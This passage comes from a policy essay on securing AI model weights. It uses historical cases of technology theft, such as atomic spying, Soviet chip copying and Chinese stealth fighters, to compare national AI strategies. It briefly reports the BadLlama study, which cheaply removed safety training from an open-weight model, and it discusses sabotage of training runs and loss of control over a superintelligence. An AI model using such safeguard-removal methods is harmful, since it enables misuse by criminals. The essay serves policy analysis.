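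Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly close together. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past (*GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a more recent estimate of six months to two years. The historian David Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). In his book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. If Fuchs saved the Soviet Union six months to two years, stopping him would have extended the American lead from four years to between four and a half and six.

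The Soviet participants disagreed about who deserved the credit. In the 1990s some former intelligence officers claimed that their information had made the bomb possible. The scientists were furious and published the secret record of their work. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid dead ends, but said it left many questions for them to answer themselves. Both groups had reputations to defend. But during the project Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientists, had written that espionage let them bypass "many very labor-intensive phases".

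Spies could not supply the Soviet bomb project with uranium. Soviet physicists had so little during the war that they couldn't have built a graphite reactor like the one Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, according to The New York Review of Books. In 1945 Soviet search teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project's scientific work, later reckoned that this saved a year, about as much time as many people think Fuchs's spying saved. The rest of the uranium had to come from mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe, which often used forced labour. In 1950 the CIA estimated that between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the Soviet project, most of them miners.

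General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, counted on a uranium shortage to slow the Soviet Union. He tried to buy up the world's high-grade ore and thought the Soviets might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. They built one sooner, using low-grade ore and a huge workforce. American intelligence made a more accurate forecast in 1946, when it predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953.

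In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that the need to acquire skill also slowed countries that copied the bomb. They interviewed American weapons designers, who said their work depended on judgement that newcomers learn by working alongside experienced colleagues. The Soviet crash programme took four years even with Fuchs's description, compared with about three for the Manhattan Project. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, anyone who later wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

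These dates are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than the interviews are. Neither country had America's money or industry after the war, and both had to build reactors before they could make plutonium, so even a team with perfect instructions would have had to wait.

### Did secrecy slow the Americans?

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the American bomb by 18 months. He said that scientists should have realised much earlier that they could separate enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, but the facts they had to combine were held in different compartments.

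Secrecy did delay early American work on the atomic bomb. In 1941 Britain sent Washington its finding that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, locked the papers in his safe. His committee didn't learn of them until Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, flew over that August to ask why nobody had replied. But this explains a delay of months, not a year and a half.

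Groves gave the official defence in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). He believed people should know whatever they needed for their own jobs and nothing more. He wrote that this protected secrets and made the project more efficient, because it kept scientists from working on other people's problems. He and Szilard detested each other (Groves had wanted to intern Szilard as an enemy alien), so neither is a neutral witness. The failure Szilard described happened mostly before Groves took over in September 1942.

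Other evidence suggests that Groves underestimated how much secrecy hurt the project. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, nobody told the workers purifying uranium that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction until Los Alamos sent people to warn them. Richard Feynman, who supervised calculations at Los Alamos, recalled that his team of young soldiers solved three problems in nine months when they didn't know what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. They had also found better ways to run their machines, so knowing the purpose wasn't the only reason they sped up.

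Los Alamos was an exception to Groves's rule. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists there talk freely with each other, and the laboratory held regular meetings on the whole design. This probably sped up the bomb, but it also let Fuchs learn far more than his own work required. If stricter rules had delayed both the Soviet and American bombs by a year, the American lead would have stayed the same.

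### Soviet microchips

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a city for microelectronics, Zelenograd, on the outskirts of Moscow. Two American engineers who had spied for the Soviet Union and then fled there helped to plan it. Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022) describes how Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of the industry, was shown a new Texas Instruments chip and ordered his engineers to make an exact copy within three months. Copying became general policy. Miller reports that a 1985 CIA study found Soviet factories were making exact replicas of Intel and Motorola chips, but always about five years late.

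A country that only copies will always be behind by at least the time it takes to make a copy. American manufacturers were doubling the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, an almost sixfold increase in five years, so by the time a Soviet copy was ready, the Americans had moved well beyond the original. Stealing the next design didn't narrow the gap, because copying it took just as long.

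Soviet engineers took so long to copy American chips because they could open up a chip and see its layout but couldn't tell how it had been made, including how pure the chemicals had been and what settings the machines had used. Soviet suppliers struggled to make materials that were pure enough, and the United States and its allies restricted sales of the best machines. Soviet factories also had less practice because they worked mainly for the armed forces, while American companies learned from making millions of chips for businesses and consumers.

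Historians often blame the policy of copying for the Soviet failure, but the country might have fallen further behind without it. A 1985 American government report said that Western machines, many of them stolen or bought illegally, had helped cut the Soviet lag from about ten years to about five. Its authors wanted tighter export controls, so they had a reason to stress how much the thefts had helped. The evidence still fits both views, because theft could have brought the Soviet Union to within about five years of the leader and copying could have kept it from getting any closer.

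### Stealth fighters and jet engines

Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). One target was the F-35, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, says that the thieves got into some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used them to reach others. He offers this as a warning to AI labs. China also had access to the wreck of an F-117, a stealth aircraft that Serbian forces shot down in 1999.

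China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22. How much it owes to theft is disputed, even within the Pentagon. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* links changes in the J-20's design to the correspondence of Su Bin, who pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal American aircraft data. James Anderson, a former Pentagon official, told Fox News that espionage had made the J-20 more advanced than it would otherwise have been. His claim is plausible but gives little indication of how many years espionage saved.

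Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, think theft helped China much less than people assume. They think a country benefits from copying only if it already has the industry to use what it takes and the knowledge can be transferred. Both conditions were easier to meet before the First World War. When Britain launched the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its naval leaders had ignored reports of the new design. Germany still built comparable ships within three to five years, partly because its steel and chemical companies could switch to making guns and armour.

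Weapons have since become far more complicated. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 now. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Small errors also matter, since three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and much of what they know is tacit, so no defector could explain how to build one.

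Sometimes even the original maker of a technology struggles to reproduce it. When the United States needed more of a secret warhead material known as Fogbank, it had few records of how it had made the material in the 1980s, and most of the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. Engineers found that an impurity in the old ingredients had been essential, and that their cleaner modern process removed it. The first producers don't seem to have known this either, so a spy who stole all their documents could still have failed to make Fogbank.

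China had the most trouble with engines. The turbine blades in a fighter engine spin in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, so they need special alloys, internal cooling channels and nearly flawless casting. Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College called these metalworking skills a "bottleneck" for China in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Already, but Not Yet*. One Chinese fighter's engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian aircraft it was based on. China spent about $22 billion on its own fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, and one exploded in a ground test in 2015. Gilli and Gilli wrote that J-20s were still flying with Russian engines or older Chinese ones.

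### The replies, and what China has done since

In The Diplomat (2019), the political scientist Robert Farley accepted Gilli and Gilli's argument about stealth fighters but doubted that it applied to most weapons. He argued that many industrial countries could build missiles and even nuclear weapons, and that whether they do depends largely on whether they want to. Because the *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technology, he thought guided bombs and missiles, which China had mastered, were a better modern comparison. He also thought Gilli and Gilli paid too little attention to export controls and to the legal arms trade, which may spread know-how better than hacking does.

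Farley also objected that China was still ahead of everyone except the United States in stealth. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli replied that second place may be worth little when a slightly better radar can find a slightly worse aircraft. They added that stealth had taken a long time to spread even without secrecy. A Soviet physicist published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and American engineering professors have published technical insights since the 1980s.

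One of Gilli and Gilli's own examples supports Farley's point about trade, that a copier can sometimes buy equipment it can't build. In the Cold War the Soviet Union learned from Americans spying for it how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines weren't precise enough to make them. Gilli and Gilli leave out that in the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba and a Norwegian arms maker illegally sold the Soviets suitable machines and controls. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though some of the improvement had begun earlier.

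China has made considerable progress on fighter engines since 2019. By 2024 all its main frontline combat aircraft were flying with Chinese engines, according to TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* (2024). Work that led to the WS-15, the engine China intended for the J-20, began in the 1990s. Prototypes reportedly produced at least 36,000 pounds of thrust, slightly more than each of the F-22's engines. Pictures from January 2026 show a new J-20A apparently flying with the WS-15. Army Recognition (2026) expects this to narrow the gap with the F-22's engines but not close it.

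19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* (2026) says the WS-15 engine is entering service, but nobody has yet shown how reliable it is. Global Times' *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A* (2026) reports Chinese state media's claim that domestic engines let the J-20 cruise at supersonic speed. According to FlightGlobal, China has also been testing two more advanced jets since December 2024, and the Pentagon thinks they could be operational by 2035.

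Gilli and Gilli were right that stolen plans didn't spare China decades of work on engines, but they were too pessimistic about its later progress. In 2019 they quoted experts who saw poor near-term prospects of narrowing the engine gap. Within about seven years, China had apparently matched the thrust of the 2005 American engine used in the F-22. The United States also made progress in that time, but it had stopped making the F-22 in 2011, so China was catching up with a fixed target.

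### Which case fits which part of AI

None of these cases is a good guide to the theft of model weights. China took 50 terabytes of fighter data and still had to learn how to build the aircraft, whereas a few terabytes of weights are a finished product that works as well as the original on suitable chips. The closest parallel is the Soviet Union's decision in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers, partly so that it could run IBM's programs. It could duplicate the programs exactly, but its first machines came out about seven years after IBM's. A country that stole an AI model would be in a similar position if it had to run the model on its own, slower chips.

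The atomic bomb is a better comparison for algorithmic insights. Fuchs's most useful information included short facts, such as which design would fail, and some of his other information was public. In August 1945 the American government published a general account of how it had made the bomb, and a Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies in translation. But Soviet physicists had to wait years for enough plutonium to test what they had learned. An AI developer with a stolen training method can try it on a small model within days, using chips it already owns. Stolen AI ideas should therefore be useful much sooner, at least until the developer needs more chips than it has.

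Large training runs depend on tacit skill, as weapons design does, but the comparison with jet engines is misleading because China starts from a stronger position in AI. When it began work on a stealth fighter in the 1990s, it had experience building only old Soviet designs of combat aircraft. Chinese AI developers are only about half a year behind and already have working clusters and experienced staff, so they meet the first of Gilli and Gilli's conditions. A researcher who leaves an American lab for Tencent can start work the next day, whereas the British scientists who returned from Los Alamos had no reactors at home. Failed experiments are also much cheaper in AI than in aviation, except for the largest training runs.

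Chip making most resembles the older cases, since a stolen design doesn't supply the materials, machines or practice that a factory needs. That is why Soviet copies arrived late and the WS-15 took around 30 years. But China today is better placed than the Soviet Union was, because its chipmakers sell to an enormous civilian market and can learn from making chips in volume. It is also hard to predict how long a shortage will delay a rival. Groves correctly identified uranium as the material that would hold the Soviet Union back, but he overestimated the delay by some 16 years.

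## What role do competing strategies give to security?

The level of security a lab needs depends on what its country plans to do with a lead. Some strategists want to keep the lead for as long as possible. Others want to use that lead time for safety work, or to prepare for when everyone has the technology. One group would rather make any bid for dominance too risky to attempt.

| Strategy | Whom security has to stop | What else has to go right |
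|---|---|---|
| Security first | The most capable states, whether they want to steal or to sabotage | The government helps, and somebody uses the lead well |
| Security with export controls | The same states, mainly from taking the weights | China stays short of chips |
| Deterrence | Terrorists, rogue insiders and small pariah states | Superpowers can see and sabotage each other's projects |
| Preparing for diffusion | Anyone who would misuse or publish a new model, for some months | Defenders act in time |
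| Agreed pacing | The most capable states, for as long as the slowdown lasts | Rivals join in, and each can check on the other |

### Security first

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants labs to secure their ideas years before they need to secure their weights. In 2024 he reasoned that labs were already discovering the methods behind the first systems able to match human experts, while the weights of those systems didn't exist yet. He wants a lead over rivals partly for safety. He argues that a country a year or two ahead can take care during the most dangerous stage of development, but one only a month or two ahead has to rush through it.

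Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, are more pessimistic about the present. They run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on the dangers of AI. After a year's work and more than 100 interviews, they consider it almost certain that China has penetrated every leading American lab. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose," they write. They think the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on the company.

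Harris and Harris argue that security has to prevent sabotage as well as theft. National security professionals told them that China might wait until an American lab was close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task), copy what it needed, quietly disrupt the lab's work and let Chinese companies complete the development. Harris and Harris also worry that Chinese-made parts in American data centres could hide backdoors and would take years to replace.

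Much of Harris and Harris's evidence comes from unnamed sources. Lab insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but no company or government has confirmed this. Harris and Harris call Chinese labs genuine contenders "even absent espionage", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no lead until the labs are secure. This is the main problem for their strategy, because even the best security doesn't slow a rival's own research.

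Aschenbrenner argues that the United States needs to stay ahead of China, because China may be able to build power stations and data centres faster and could then win on scale if its models were equally good. He also expects the government to impose drastic security eventually, and thinks labs will lose less time by tightening their rules gradually than by doing it all at once in a crisis.

He is optimistic that secrets can stay secret, and points to trading firms such as Jane Street. People in the business told him that an hour's conversation could give away enough to wipe out a firm's advantage, yet these firms stay ahead. But trading firms have protections that AI labs lack. They can pay departing staff to sit out a year or more before joining a competitor, which California's ban on non-competes makes almost impossible for labs there. They also rarely face a foreign intelligence service.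 Even so, they don't keep every secret. In 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, accusing them of taking a valuable strategy.

### Security with export controls

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants secure labs and tight limits on chips. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that some secrets worth $100 million amount to a few lines of code. Such secrets are much easier to smuggle out than a data centre. The same month, Anthropic asked the US government to tighten export controls and set up channels for intelligence agencies to warn labs about threats.

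On this view, a lab can tolerate losing some of its ideas, because a rival without enough chips can't make full use of them. The lab still has to protect its weights, because export controls will never stop a government from getting the few servers it needs to plan cyberattacks with a stolen model.

Critics of export controls say the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which will eventually make it immune to American pressure. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips over the H200 partly supports this view, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

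Amodei's reply, in a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), is that China is "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity. He thinks the critical period for building a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" will very likely fall within those years, so the controls only have to hold until then. If he is right, a self-sufficient China in 2035 would come too late to matter. If the decisive systems take until the late 2030s, the controls may have lost American companies their Chinese customers and sped up a competitor. People who disagree about export controls often also disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

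The Trump administration follows a looser version of the same strategy. Bessent said that American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He also said that the government had curtailed remote access to chips. But the government still licenses sales of the H200, and Amodei sees "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry by selling it chips.

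### Deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that no superpower will stand by while another builds a superintelligence. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain dominance, its rivals would stop it. They might begin by spying and covertly sabotaging training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

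A state might intervene because it fears that a rival will command a superintelligence, or that the rival will build one it can't control. Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, stressed the second danger in an essay on 22 November 2026. He found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of something a thousand times smarter, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that shares this fear has a motive for sabotage even if it trusts its rival's intentions.

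Under deterrence, labs need enough security to keep weights from terrorists, rogue insiders and small hostile states, which have too little to lose to be deterred by the threat of sabotage. Security strong enough to keep out a superpower could make things worse, because a rival that saw such a lab being built might attack before it became too hard to monitor or disrupt. Deterrence therefore conflicts with the first strategy, since the secure facility Aschenbrenner wants is roughly what would alarm China most.

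Sabotage only works as a deterrent if the other side notices the danger in time. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not an algorithmic breakthrough inside it, and an AI system doing research looks much like one serving customers. The scenario that Harris and Harris describe raises another difficulty: a rival able to get into a lab to sabotage it may be able to copy the model first, in which case the sabotage puts the rival ahead instead of restoring a balance.

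Hendrycks and colleagues answer that projects of this size are hard to hide or protect from attack, and that spies will fill in much of what satellites miss. They also want superpowers to tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular steps. The mere prospect of losing a hundred-billion-dollar data centre might make a government cautious, so deterrence doesn't require certainty. But each side must be able to judge the other's progress fairly well, and outsiders currently struggle to tell even how good each side's unreleased models are. Theft is a worse problem, because the victim could stop a stolen model from running only by attacking the thief's own data centres.

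### Preparing for diffusion

Helen Toner doubts that anyone can keep a dangerous capability scarce for long. In an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she pointed out that the cost of matching a given model falls quickly, so a government trying to stop it from spreading would have to control more and more people and computers. But there is always a delay between when a capability first appears in a leading lab and when almost anyone can have it. She calls this delay an adaptation buffer and thinks societies should use it to build defences.

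On this view, a lead is useful mainly for the warning it gives. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts protective measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against it and those that remedy the damage. For an AI system that can break into hospital networks, these might be keeping the system away from criminals, repairing the flaws it exploits, and making sure hospitals can restore their records from backups.

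Anthropic tried to create such a buffer by restricting the release of Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Kimi K3, out by early September, was still well behind it at offensive hacking, so defenders had at least five months before the best published model caught up.

Security has a limited but important role in this strategy: preventing a theft from cutting the buffer short. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and keeps it to itself, the buffer ends for that service's targets, but hospitals still have time to prepare for attacks by ordinary criminals. If the thief posts the model online, the buffer ends for everyone that day.

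In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published several of the National Security Agency's hacking tools, and in May the WannaCry attack used one to spread across the world. Microsoft had released a fix in March. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, many of which hadn't applied the fix or were running outdated software.

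That case is also a good argument against relying on buffers. Two months and a free repair weren't enough, and AI may expose thousands of flaws at once, some of them in machines that are hard to update. For some dangers, a few months may be too short to develop an adequate defence. Protecting a population from a new virus, for instance, could take much longer than it takes for open models to become capable of helping to design one.

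Toner replies that the capability will spread anyway, so the only choice is whether to prepare. AI may also help the defenders, because the model that finds a flaw can often write the repair. But somebody still has to install it, and hospitals that failed to install a repair in 2017 won't necessarily be quicker next time. Keeping a model inside the lab for longer would give them more time. Unlike the first two strategies, this one is still useful if a rival eventually catches up.

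### Agreed pacing

In September 2026 Amodei called for the companies themselves to slow down. According to the news agency ANI, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

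Amodei worries that governments can't keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

President Trump thinks the leader would be foolish to slow down. After hosting Xi Jinping in Washington that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice what public tests suggest. He also said he didn't want to open American AI up to China, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." China has its own reason to be reluctant, since an agreement that froze everyone in place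 would leave it second.

Supporters of talks reply that the United States gains from them even without a slowdown. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that discussing AI safety gives Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China learns from the talks too, because an American official who explains how a lab tests its unreleased models will reveal something about what those models can do.

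Embedded evaluators pose the same problem on a smaller scale. They need access to unreleased models and to the people who build them, so each evaluator is another possible insider threat. A lab can limit the risk by vetting evaluators and letting them run tests without being able to copy anything.

### What the November meeting produced

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Bessent said on 10 November that their next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance this dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them.

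Trump and Xi met on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that this agreement did not appear in any of the written statements after the talks. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they haven't defined a major operation. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for better coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

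Neither side appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or any limit on development. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding mainly extends an old one to other military action. The two countries also continued to compete. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips abroad, and two Chinese ministries objected.

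Some in Washington want a slowdown. After reading Wang's essay, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But Trump opposes any international regulation that might "control or stifle" the technology, so an agreement to slow down seems unlikely while he is in office.

### Theft during a slowdown

Suppose a lab with a six-month lead stops training new models for four months to work on safety. It still leads by two months at the end if its security holds, but it loses the whole lead immediately if a rival copies its best model on the first day. A stolen model normally loses value as the victim trains better ones, but while the lab isn't training, the stolen copy stays as good as the lab's best model.

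The rival can also keep going. How far it gets depends on its chips:

| Rival's compute, compared with the leader's | Rival's position after the leader's four-month pause |
|---|---|
| One tenth | Less than three weeks ahead |
| Equal | Almost four months ahead |

These figures come from the lag formula and assume the usual growth rates, ideas that reach the rival six months late, and a rival that trains the stolen model further. They would be higher if the stolen model could do much of the rival's research. Still, export controls make a slowdown considerably less dangerous, which is one reason Amodei can support both without contradicting himself.

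A long pause also gives thieves more chances. If the risk of losing the weights is 3% a month, it grows to 11% over four months and 31% over a year. A government that thinks its labs are insecure may therefore refuse to slow down even when it believes slowing down would be safer.

However, poor security is also a reason not to race. If a rival will steal each new model anyway, the leader's advances also help the rival, and racing gives the rival dangerous models sooner. Pausing at least leaves the rival no newer models to steal. Poor security makes it harder for the leader to use its lead to slow down safely, but it also makes the lead less valuable. Whether the leader should race or pause depends on whether it is more afraid of the rival or of the technology.

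### Reasons for security that don't depend on a lead

Even someone who doesn't care which country is ahead has good reason to want model weights kept secure. A lab that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, close a criminal's account and correct faults it finds, but it can do none of this for a stolen copy.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards cheaply. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to undo most of the safety training in a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2, with little loss in its general abilities. Terrorists who wanted help with a biological weapon would therefore value a stolen frontier model even if they could run only one copy.

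Stopping criminals takes only about SL3 on RAND's scale, so a lab could deal with most of this danger long before it could hold off China. But securing a frontier model keeps its abilities from criminals only until someone publishes an equally capable one. Criminals can already download open models about half a year behind the best, and can remove their safeguards as easily as those of a stolen model.

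Security also makes promises between rivals more believable. If two countries agreed not to train models beyond a certain size, inspectors would look for very large training runs, which take thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A country that stole a forbidden model wouldn't need such a run, so its own data centres could pass every inspection. A third country that had never signed the agreement could steal the model too.

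The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on has a similar weakness. If an American model attacked a Chinese bank, American officials could tell Beijing with some confidence whether an American company had been running it only if they knew that no copies had escaped. Otherwise the operator might be a criminal gang, another government or even a unit of the Chinese state, and neither side could easily prove which.
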